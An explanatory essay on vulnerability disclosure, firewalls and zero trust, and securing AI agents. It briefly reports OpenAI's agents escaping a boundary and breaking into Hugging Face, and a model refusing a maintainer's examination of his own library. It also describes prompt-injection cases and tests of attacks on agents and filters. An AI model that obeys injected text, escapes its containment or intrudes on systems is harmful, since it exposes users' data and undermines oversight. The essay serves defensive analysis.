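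Hosted models have a big advantage over older software because the developer can change the model for every customer at once, whereas each website had to install the Heartbleed patch for itself. But outsiders usually can't see when a hosted model has changed, so the person who reported a flaw may not know whether the developer fixed it or the agent just didn't show it when they tested again.

### Is it a vulnerability at all?

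The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability partly as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". FLARE-AI defines a flaw in nearly the same words but adds safety and other undesirable effects, and most of the dispute is about that addition.

People who want to count harmful model behaviour as a vulnerability can argue that if an agent sends a stranger your emails, it makes little difference to you whether the cause was a missing length check or a model's poor judgement. An identifier would also let customers and response teams track the problem. Opponents can argue that language models inherently follow text, so every new wording that misleads one could become a separate entry in a list that already has a backlog. Administrators would also have nothing to install if an identifier came without a fix.

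The CVE programme largely leaves this decision to the organisation that assigns the identifier, which for a big vendor's products is normally the vendor. Vendors have different rules about what they accept. Longpre and colleagues found that Google divides attacks that use prompts into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. It sends complaints about content elsewhere. Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Vendors generally accepted reports about unauthorised access to data but often excluded jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. One justification, quoted in the study's title, was that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features".

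Three identifiers show where the line falls in practice:

| Identifier | Product | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Injected text could make it disclose a user's data. Microsoft fixed this on its own servers. |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor, a coding agent | It could create sensitive settings files without the user's approval. Version 1.3.9 fixed this. |
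| CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow, a tool for building agents | Outsiders could run code on the server without logging in. |

The Langflow vulnerability is an ordinary programming mistake in an AI product. The other two depended on a model following injected text, but they got CVE identifiers because in each case a particular product failed to protect something from the model's mistake. FLARE-AI's background review counts only two CVEs related to machine learning, from 2020 and 2023, which is clearly too few if products like these are included.

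Giving identifiers to products rather than tendencies is a sensible compromise, since each identifier is then attached to something a vendor can repair. But it leaves out some serious flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of how the models pursued a difficult task, with no attacker or misleading text involved. CVE has no obvious place for that kind of flaw.

### Legal protection for AI researchers

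A researcher's legal protection can also depend on whether the behaviour they report counts as a vulnerability. The US Justice Department's 2022 instruction not to charge good-faith researchers covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so someone who tests whether an agent gives biased or dangerous answers can't be sure it protects them. In October 2024 US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for such research on generative AI, partly because they thought the main obstacle was companies' control over access to their services, which copyright law does not govern.

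A developer can suspend a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, and most serious testing of a model's safeguards involves breaking them. Companies' promises to protect researchers therefore matter more for AI than they did for software that researchers could buy and take apart at home. In January 2026 the bounty company HackerOne published a standard promise covering AI research, which other companies can adopt. Longpre and colleagues still consider such protections essential and researchers' liability unresolved.

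### More reports than maintainers can handle

AI has made it much easier to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI models or defences against these attacks, but software maintainers without that commercial interest describe the same change.

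Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a free program for copying files to online storage. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month, according to a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. About 75 per cent of them contained something worth looking at, so he could not ignore them. CVE identifiers that used to arrive in two or three days were taking three or four weeks, and he had to publish fixes marked "CVE-PENDING".

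The developers of the strongest models face the same shortage of people to write repairs. From April 2026, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Claude Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 critical vulnerabilities, while maintainers had patched almost 100. This gap is partly normal early in a project, because bugs have to be found before they can be fixed. But the people who know about a confirmed vulnerability have to keep it secret until it is patched.

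### Ten minutes

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how short-lived such a secret can be. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, received a private report of a vulnerability in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. The finder had used Anthropic's Claude Fable. After some discussion, Madhavapeddy quietly posted a proposed fix in public for colleagues to check, a review that normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his own web server began to receive requests that matched the flaw.

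One server's log can't prove that the senders had read his fix, since automated scanners constantly try common weaknesses. Separately, before he looked at the details of the report, he gave an AI agent only a rough idea of the problem, and the agent found several related flaws and produced a working exploit in under a minute. An embargo protects users only if outsiders need the details to exploit a flaw, and in this case the agent didn't need them.

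He also cites a figure from Google's security researchers, who put the average time between a patch and the first exploitation at minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. A negative average means that many attackers had the vulnerability before any patch existed, so it measures how often secrecy fails rather than how quickly attackers turn a published fix into an exploit.

### The PHP emergency

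In October 2026 the same pressures affected PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Two vulnerabilities could let a stranger take control of a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how long one of them had gone unfixed.

A developer saw the first signs of the weakness in 2024 while repairing a problem an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the weakness, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

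AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported that attackers could exploit the weakness. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz found it with AI tools on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. PHP acknowledged Wiz's report on 21 September, according to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), although its developers had been working on the fix since Calif's report.

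Three discoveries in nine days are hard to reconcile with RAND's low estimate of how often outsiders rediscover a secret vulnerability. Calif and OpenAI were examining the same code under the same programme, so the discoveries were not a random sample. Still, anyone relying on a long embargo now has to assume that other people are examining the same software with similar tools.

This embargo lasted ten weeks and failed two days before its planned end. On 20 October the CVE identifiers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. Early the next day Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, sent the fix to its customers before the official release. The foundation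 complained that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation had justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports did not hold up.

The foundation released its patches on 21 October, a day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The patches covered only recent versions of PHP, and a scan by VirusTotal found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions too old to be covered.

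How much damage attackers did is less clear. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the patches came out, but those attempts may have failed. According to Greig, the foundation had examined several supposed exploits that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Even a low count of break-ins wouldn't settle that, because quick patching and switching sites off may have kept the count low.

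### A clearinghouse in Washington

Three teams reported the same weakness in PHP, duplicating a good deal of work. The White House had set up a clearinghouse in July 2026 partly to prevent such duplication. It lets AI developers and companies that run essential services share vulnerabilities found by AI and coordinate their responses. In Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says the clearinghouse includes developers of open-source AI models, but he does not name them.

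President Trump's order gave the job to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Defense Department and the NSA, but not to CISA, which pays for the CVE programme. Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be part of the reporting chain. That would be useful because maintainers like Craig-Wood most need warning and help, while large AI developers and banks can already contact one another directly. It is unclear how far the clearinghouse reaches these maintainers.

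### Shorter embargoes

If attackers can find a vulnerability from a hint, keeping it secret for 45 or 90 days mostly delays the defenders. Some open-source maintainers assume that anyone could repeat a discovery made with AI, so they see little point in an embargo. Stanley (2026), summing up a debate on an open-source security mailing list in April, advised colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

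Stanley also recorded the reasonable objection that AI services were slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find the same flaw was like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Madhavapeddy's experience four months later weakens this objection when outsiders have a hint, but it still has some force without one.

The more practical difficulty is that a safe patch takes time to prepare. When the PHP secret leaked, the foundation was still packaging its fix and could not release it immediately. One contributor to the April debate suggested that anyone who goes public should at least use their AI to supply a patch. May (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, warned that simple patches that look good can hide serious problems. His example was a small change that Debian, a version of Linux, made to OpenSSL in 2006. The change made encryption keys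 easy to guess, and nobody noticed until 2008.

As a compromise, some Linux developers have published fixes while keeping quiet about their importance. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by jefftk, describes a case in which an outsider noticed such a fix, worked out what it was for and told everyone. AI makes these fixes easier to spot and understand, so the compromise will probably fail more often.

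### Continuous releases

Madhavapeddy wants faster patching and releases, so that users receive a fix before attackers can use it. Google already sends small security updates for its Chrome browser directly to users. This works because Google controls the update system. But Madhavapeddy admits that the maintainers of a library like cohttp do not control the products that contain it.

Speed also causes mistakes. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities in November, including one that the October fix had not fully closed. People who had rushed to install the October release had to update again.

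Some security engineers give the opposite advice and tell people to wait before updating. In 2025, William Woodruff argued for waiting about a week before installing new versions of software components, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into an update and someone usually catches it within days. Both pieces of advice are reasonable. A maintainer could mark urgent security fixes so that users install them at once and let other updates wait, but attackers would then look for ways to get that mark.

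### Restricting who knows

AI developers can also limit who can use their models to look for vulnerabilities, or who can see the results. OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives defenders a head start if the developer gives access to the right ones. PHP got help from Mythos, but Madhavapeddy was not on Anthropic's list, and Claude Fable refused when he tried to examine his own library. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro examined it instead, and an attacker could have used that model just as easily.

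Anthropic and OpenAI went further in December 2026 by restricting the findings themselves. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes the weaknesses as mathematical and no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

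A few months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* publicly described how Mythos weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use, while the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

The best argument for secrecy in this case is that defenders don't need the details. They can protect their systems by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the government was already urging everyone to adopt. Both companies plan to finish moving their own in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Replacing cryptography takes far longer than installing a patch, so publishing the methods could leave many systems exposed for years.

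But people deciding how urgently to act had little information to rely on. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. The Rupture Brief also objects that two companies and a few officials now hold knowledge that affects everyone.

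Cryptographers usually come to trust a system because many people have tried to break it in public. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks, since the world is just now choosing the replacements. Secret results contribute much less to that process. Secrecy may also not last, since two companies separately made such discoveries within a few months. Under CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and Google's 90-day one, everyone at least knew when a secret would end, but the joint statement gives no date.

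## How did firewalls become the standard defence, and where did they fail?

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it, and large organisations had too many computers to be sure that every one was patched. Around the time of the Morris worm, AT&T's Bell Labs checked 1,300 of its own machines and found known security holes in more than 300, according to *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990).

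A firewall is a machine, or a small group of machines, that sits between a private network and the internet and passes only the traffic its owner's policy allows. Firewalls let administrators concentrate on securing a few computers at the boundary and largely trust whatever was inside, an approach called perimeter defence. Within a few years, firewalls were the usual protection for company networks, although their designers had described their main weakness from the start.

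### One link to watch

In *Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways* (1989), Jeffrey Mogul of Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large computer maker, pointed out that connecting a company to the internet gave outsiders access to every computer it owned. The company would have to secure all of them, "no small feat when it involves tens of thousands of poorly-managed workstations". Blocking unwanted traffic at the link meant far fewer computers had to be secure.

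The Morris worm had already tested this idea fairly well. AT&T's only official link to the internet in 1988 was a machine called arpa, which ran neither sendmail nor fingerd, the two programs whose flaws the worm exploited. The worm never got into AT&T's internal network. But AT&T had a second, unguarded link. Cheswick admits the company was lucky, because only a few machines at the other end had a record of that link, and their owners shut them down before the worm could cross.

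### Packet filters

Mogul's program, screend, was a packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall. Besides its addresses, a packet normally carries a port number for each end, which identifies the service it is meant for. Mail servers, for example, listen on port 25. The filter works like this:

1. A packet arrives at the machine that joins the two networks, and the operating system hands the packet's header to screend.
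2. Screend compares the addresses, protocol and port numbers with a list of rules, starting at the top.
3. The first rule that matches decides whether the packet goes through.
4. If no rule matches, screend normally rejects the packet.

*Network Firewalls*, Ingham and Forrest's survey of the technology, dates packet filtering for security from Mogul's paper. But Mogul himself noted that most commercial routers could already screen packets by address, and that Cisco's could also screen them by port number.

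The difficulty is in writing the rules. Cheswick and Bellovin (1994), in *Firewall Gateways*, a chapter of their book *Firewalls and Internet Security*, work through the case of a company that wants to exchange mail with the outside world. It also wants to refuse mail from a site called SPIGOT, which keeps trying to send several gigabytes at a time. Put together, their rules look roughly like this:

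| Action | From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | SPIGOT, any port | Anyone, any port | Refuse the unwanted site |
| Allow | Anyone, any port | Mail gateway, port 25 | Incoming mail |
| Allow | Mail gateway, port 25 | Anyone, any port | Replies to incoming mail |
| Allow | Inside machines, any port | Anyone, port 25 | Outgoing mail |
| Allow, if the ACK flag is set | Anyone, port 25 | Inside machines, any port | Replies to outgoing mail |
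| Block | Anyone | Anyone | Everything else |

The condition about the ACK flag is easy to leave out. An administrator who wants to admit replies from other people's mail servers might allow any packet that comes from port 25. But attackers choose the port numbers on their own machines, so anyone who sent from port 25 could reach every service on every computer inside. The ACK flag is a bit in the TCP header that is set, with rare exceptions, on every packet in a connection except the opening request. Requiring it therefore stops outsiders from opening connections but still admits their replies.

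Cheswick and Bellovin thought packet filters were useful but far too easy to get wrong.

### Application gateways

Cheswick's gateway for AT&T let no packets through. It used two machines joined by a private link. Outsiders could reach the first, inet, which held nothing secret because Cheswick assumed that someone might eventually take it over. The second, r70, was inside the company and would do only three things for inet: pass mail to approved machines, connect users who had proved their identity, and keep a log.

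An employee logging in from outside went through these steps:

1. The employee connects to inet, which relays everything to r70.
2. R70 sends a random number.
3. The employee types the number into a device the size of a calculator, which encrypts it with a secret key and displays the result.
4. The employee sends back the result. If it is correct, r70 makes the connection to a machine inside. After three wrong answers it hangs up.

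An eavesdropper gained little by recording the exchange, because r70 would send a different number next time.

For outgoing connections, employees used a proxy, a program on the gateway that makes the connection for them and copies the data across. Digital's proxies also examined that data. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) describes a file-transfer proxy that could block the command for sending files out. Another proxy, for remote logins, slowed outgoing data to 1,200 baud, which was fast enough for typing but too slow to be practical for copying large files out of the company.

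But each new service needed its own proxy, and users often needed special programs. Transfers through AT&T's gateway were also much slower than a direct connection.

### Stateful inspection

A simple packet filter checks every packet separately, which leaves a gap in the rules above. An attacker can send a packet with the ACK flag set even when no connection exists. The filter lets it in and relies on the computer inside to reject it. Ingham and Forrest mention software that could map a company's internal network with such packets as if the firewall weren't there. UDP, a simpler protocol than TCP, has no ACK flag, so Cheswick and Bellovin advised companies to block nearly all UDP traffic.

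Stateful inspection closes this gap by keeping a table of open connections. When a computer inside sends a request, the firewall adds an entry to the table, and it admits a packet from outside only if the packet matches an entry. UDP entries expire after a short time. Most company firewalls now also examine the content to some extent.

### A product anyone could buy

According to Avolio's *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years*, Digital delivered the first commercial gateway firewall to a chemical company on 13 June 1991. Trusted Information Systems released a free firewall toolkit in October 1993. In 1994 Check Point introduced a firewall that administrators could set up with icons and a mouse instead of by editing text files. That December the US government published an introduction to firewalls, NIST's *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*.

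Companies adopted firewalls quickly, probably in part because they could install them on their own, without waiting for anyone else to fix security flaws. Response teams, by contrast, had to persuade victims to call, and people who reported vulnerabilities had to persuade vendors to act.

Firewalls also seemed to work. Digital's gateways protected more than 30,000 computers, and Ranum reported no known break-ins in over six years. When somebody found a hole in the mail software, Digital could protect the whole network by patching one machine.

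### The soft centre

Cheswick pointed out the weakness in the same 1990 paper that described the new gateway. The old gateway had left AT&T's internal machines untested, "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", so anyone who got past it would find hundreds of easy targets. Cheswick's team scanned the internal machines for holes and pestered their administrators. It also watched for unofficial links to the internet, which would let attackers bypass the gateway.

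Other people soon found more ways through or around the firewall. In April 1991, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Internet security?* warned that filtering by port can't stop an insider who works with an accomplice outside, since even the most harmless-looking port can carry their traffic. Cheswick and Bellovin described how two such people could wrap forbidden packets inside permitted ones. They also described a sendmail bug that certain header lines in a message could trigger. Their own firewall passed those lines along unchecked, so the message did its damage inside.

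Cheswick meant his phrase as a criticism, but others drew different conclusions from it. Ranum quoted it two years later and decided that, because nobody could secure 30,000 machines, "the shell needs to be very crunchy indeed". By 2010 the research company Forrester was calling it an "old saying" that a good network resembles an M&M sweet, crunchy on the outside with "a soft chewy center".

### Sensible economy or delayed repair?

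Some engineers disliked firewalls from the beginning. Attackers target the computers on a network rather than the network itself, so these critics thought each computer should be secure without a firewall. They saw firewalls as an excuse for not fixing the computers. Supporters replied that administrators were often short of staff or had no control over the machines they were supposed to protect.

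Cheswick and Bellovin agreed that computers ought to resist attack but thought they probably couldn't. Their book's *Introduction* (1994) argues this as a mock proof. All programs have bugs, and large programs have even more than their size suggests. A program that nobody runs can do no harm, so an exposed machine should run as few programs as possible, and those should be small. Ordinary computers run many large programs, so they belong behind a firewall. In the same year, Bellovin called firewalls "a network response to a host security problem", according to *Firewalls*, his Columbia University course slides. Better network protocols would not remove the need for firewalls, because the real problem was that programmers did not know how to write secure software.

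In *Using screend to Implement IP/TCP Security Policies* (1991), Mogul wrote that only securing every computer would give complete protection, and that filtering was "perhaps less secure but certainly more feasible".

Cheswick and Bellovin called strong security on each machine a necessity and recommended extra firewalls within a company, which AT&T used. But Ingham and Forrest later found that many organisations "consciously decide not to secure the machines inside their firewall", because securing them is expensive and never finished.

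For a single company in 1994, I think it is hard to fault the decision to buy a firewall.

An organisation could not rewrite the software it depended on, but it could install a firewall, which stopped a lot of attacks. When everyone did this, customers had less reason to demand better software, because they could protect bad software with a firewall, and vendors had less reason to write it.

Nobody has measured how large this effect was. The 300 vulnerable machines at Bell Labs were behind a gateway, which fits the critics' view, but there is no comparable figure for a network without one. Vendors were also slow to fix their products before firewalls were common, as GAO found after the Morris worm.

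In the book's preface (1994), Cheswick and Bellovin hoped that newer systems would be inherently more secure. Avolio called firewalls "a stopgap measure" in June 1994, but later withdrew the remark and argued that there would always be a need to control traffic between networks.

### When the inside stopped being safe

Bellovin's slides, from about 25 years after the book, list three conditions that a firewall needs in order to work well, and find that none of them holds any longer in a large company:

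- **All traffic has to pass through one point.** A large company now has hundreds or thousands of links that bypass the firewall, and employees carry laptops and phones in and out.
- **The computers inside need similar rules.** They have become too varied for that.
- **Everything inside has to be trustworthy.** With so many machines, some are probably infected at any given time.

The last condition depends heavily on the network's size. Suppose each computer has a one in 1,000 chance of being infected, independently of the others. A department with 20 computers has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one infection. A network the size of Digital's, with 30,000 computers, would have about 30 infected machines on average. This is why Bellovin still recommends firewalls for small departments, single computers and devices such as printers that can't protect themselves.

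Remote access made it harder to define where a company's network ended. From the 1990s, companies let travelling staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that usually ends at the firewall. The encryption stops eavesdroppers, but an attacker who controls the employee's laptop, or has stolen the password, can enter through the same link. Several worms of the early 2000s also reached company networks on infected laptops.

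Nearly every firewall lets web traffic out, so software makers began to send other kinds of data over the web's protocol, HTTP. A rule that allows traffic on the web ports therefore allows almost anything. Ingham and Forrest list HTTP's use as a "universal transport protocol" among the challenges that firewalls faced. Web servers also have to accept requests from strangers, and in 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms used such requests to attack Microsoft's web server software.

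### The Jericho Forum

In the summer of 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs began discussing what they called deperimeterisation, the disappearance of a clear boundary around a company's network. They founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004 (Howells, *World without frontiers*). Their companies needed to share data with partners and let staff work anywhere, and firewalls hindered both. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history of the movement, adds that firewalls were becoming hard to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety.

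The Jericho Forum (2007) declared that deperimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". The Forum published a list of "commandments" for security without a perimeter, including that protection should suit the particular thing at risk and that devices should communicate using open, secure protocols. The conference paper *The Jericho Forum* (2005) sketched a network in which every system defends itself, while a shared service checks who users are and what they may do.

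The Forum closed in October 2013, announcing that its work was done. Dobson and Hietala (2013) described deperimeterisation as an established fact that the whole industry understood. It was reasonable to say that the industry understood the problem, but most companies still relied on the perimeter.

### Zero trust

The idea spread further under the name "zero trust", which Kindervag (2010) proposed in *No More Chewy Centers*, a Forrester report whose title recalls Cheswick's phrase. A zero-trust network treats all traffic as untrusted, wherever it comes from. Kindervag argued, as CU Times' *Trust No One* (2010) summarised it, that attackers often got past the perimeter and sometimes stayed for years, able to reach everything inside. He also worried about trusted employees who turned against their employers, and wanted administrators to stop "trusting packets as if they are people", as Prince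 (2010) put it in *Is Trust Dead in Enterprise Security?*.

Google provided the best-known example. After hackers in China broke into its network in 2009, it began to build a system called BeyondCorp, which Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described in 2014. An employee who wants to open an internal program first reaches a proxy, which checks that Google manages the laptop and keeps it up to date, and that the employee has signed in properly. Access then depends on the rules for that program, and an employee on the office network has no advantage over one in a café.

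In August 2020 NIST published a general version of this design, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). One component decides whether to allow each request, based on the person's identity, the state of the device and the sensitivity of the resource. Another component, placed in front of the resource, enforces the decision and can end the session if something changes. Both components have to be reliable, so the design still requires trust despite its name. It moves that trust from the network to the systems that check people and devices.

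President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan for zero trust in May 2021. A White House memorandum of January 2022 gave them until the end of September 2024 to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, encrypt traffic inside their networks, and make at least one internal system safely usable over the open internet.

Cheswick described the soft centre 30 years before NIST published a replacement for it, and almost 32 years before the government set agencies a deadline. The general remedy was already known in 1991, when Mogul wrote that experts generally agreed that encryption and proper authentication were the best protection for networked computers, and that screend would be much less necessary if everyone had them. Companies could not easily get them at the time. Later, the obstacle was more often old software that could not check who was using it.

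### How far it has spread

In a survey that the research company Gartner published in April 2024, 63 per cent of organisations had at least partly put a zero-trust strategy in place, but for most of them it covered half or less of their systems. That autumn, the US government's chief information officer said that the largest agencies had finished more than 90 per cent of their assigned zero-trust tasks. Neither figure measures how much safer the organisations became, and prevented break-ins are harder to count than finished tasks.

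Most organisations have also kept their firewalls, which have become targets themselves. Cheswick and Bellovin wanted an exposed machine to run only a few small programs. Manufacturers have since added VPNs, virus scanning and web filtering to firewalls, and Bellovin concedes in his slides that their code is no longer small or simple. A vulnerability in a firewall can be worse than one in an ordinary computer, because the firewall is connected to both the internet and the private network.

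Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that 22 per cent of break-ins through software vulnerabilities involved VPNs and other devices at the network's edge, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Owners had fully patched only about 54 per cent of the edge-device vulnerabilities in the study, and the median time to patch was 32 days. Stolen passwords were still a slightly more common way in than all software vulnerabilities combined.

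In January 2024 CISA gave federal agencies about 48 hours to disconnect Ivanti VPN devices because attackers were exploiting them. CISA itself had to take two systems offline after intruders got in through Ivanti products it used. In September 2025 it issued another emergency order, about Cisco firewalls.

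## Can agents be secured by putting a boundary around them?

In the 1990s, companies could not secure every computer, so they put a boundary around their computers and controlled what crossed it. Companies that deploy AI agents have mostly done the same with the agents. Developers can't make a model reliably ignore hostile text, but they can decide which files, networks and accounts it can reach.

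OpenAI's agents escaped such a boundary before they attacked Hugging Face. But an agent can also do harm without escaping, by using access its owner deliberately gave it.

### One message to an email agent

Suppose a shop owner has an agent that can read and send email. A supplier writes to arrange a delivery, and the owner tells the agent to answer. The agent reads the message, checks the owner's calendar and offers a free hour on Thursday. Now suppose the supplier's message also asks for a copy of the whole week's calendar. If the agent attaches one, the calendar goes from the same account to the same person as the answer the owner wanted.

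The usual boundaries would each stop some kinds of harm, but the calendar could get past all of them:

| Boundary | What it can stop | Why the calendar may still go out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Reading other files or changing software on the computer | The agent needs the mailbox and the calendar for its work |
| Network allowlist (the addresses an agent may contact) | Sending data to an unknown server | The mail server is on the list |
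| Limited permissions and a separate account | Making payments or using the owner's other accounts | The task requires permission to read and send |
| Gateway that checks recipients | Forwarding mail to a stranger | The supplier is an approved recipient |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | Injected instructions that look suspicious | The request looks like ordinary business |
| Human approval | Anything the person notices | People approve most requests |

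*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a more serious case. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one email contains a payment request from a stranger. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service can check that the second agent's credential is valid, but it has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls this failure "authority confusion", meaning that the agent treats outside text as sufficient reason to act.

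The Frontier Model Forum recommends looking at three abilities together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with the outside. Some practitioners call the combination the "lethal trifecta". Untrusted content can trick an agent with all three into sending private data out, but an agent that lacks any one of them can't leak data this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on a similar rule: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a supplier's email shouldn't be able to open its owner's calendar, because the supplier can't. That would keep the calendar private, but the agent could no longer check it for a free hour.

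### Approval by people and by software

Human approval is attractive because a person can judge things that a fixed rule can't. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, each new capability needs configuring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it only 13.6 per cent of the time. That rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent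 after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated filter, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and in August 2026 it became the default for individual and team plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts users less, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, but only a very large difference in care would account for the whole gap. Users do look harder at some requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of single commands.

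The filter is also fallible. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past it, and the filter missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after improvements. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the attackers had tuned those attempts against an older Claude model, which makes the result less reassuring. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which attack success rose from near zero to more than 90 per cent when attackers adapted to defences inside the model.

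### Treating an agent like an operating system

An operating system lets many programs and users share a computer even if some of them can't be trusted. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need the same arrangement. It compares the language model to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and the network. The agent's tools correspond to the requests a user can make of the kernel. A kernel is supposed to stay secure however its users behave, and the researchers want an agent to stay secure even when someone has misled its model.

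Some existing defences, such as sandboxes and network filtering, can be applied to agents with little change. Permissions need more adaptation. A phone app declares which permissions it needs when the user installs it, and an agent's add-ons could do the same, so that a weather add-on could not read email.

Process isolation, which stops one program from reading another's memory, is harder to copy for agents because every tool's output goes into the same text that the model reads next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs. Processors can also mark parts of memory as data and block them from running as instructions, but this protection is the hardest to copy, and language models have no reliable equivalent.

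The researchers then tried 16 attacks on four open-source assistants, mostly with the recommended settings. OpenClaw is the most popular. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, Nanobot is a deliberately small program, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
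|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxes blocked most attempts to steal passwords or change the agent's own code, though small gaps let one such attack through in IronClaw and another in NemoClaw. None of the four systems had deliberate internal isolation, and on all of them one user could get the agent to reveal a secret another user had told it. All four would also send messages to people who had never contacted them.

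When Pirch and colleagues replaced the original model, Qwen3.5, with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, although they had not adapted the attacks to the new model. On IronClaw, 6 of the 7 still worked. They conclude that the choice of model has little effect on many of these attacks, which fits the IronClaw result better than the OpenClaw one. A more careful model evidently helps, but it can't be relied on to make up for missing isolation.

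### A checkpoint on the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that whoever might break a rule should not enforce it. It proposes pairing each agent with a separate program, called a sidecar, and routing all the agent's messages and requests through it. The sidecar can allow a request, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person. Its rules come from a central server that the agent can't reach, and an agent can't contact anyone until a rule permits it.

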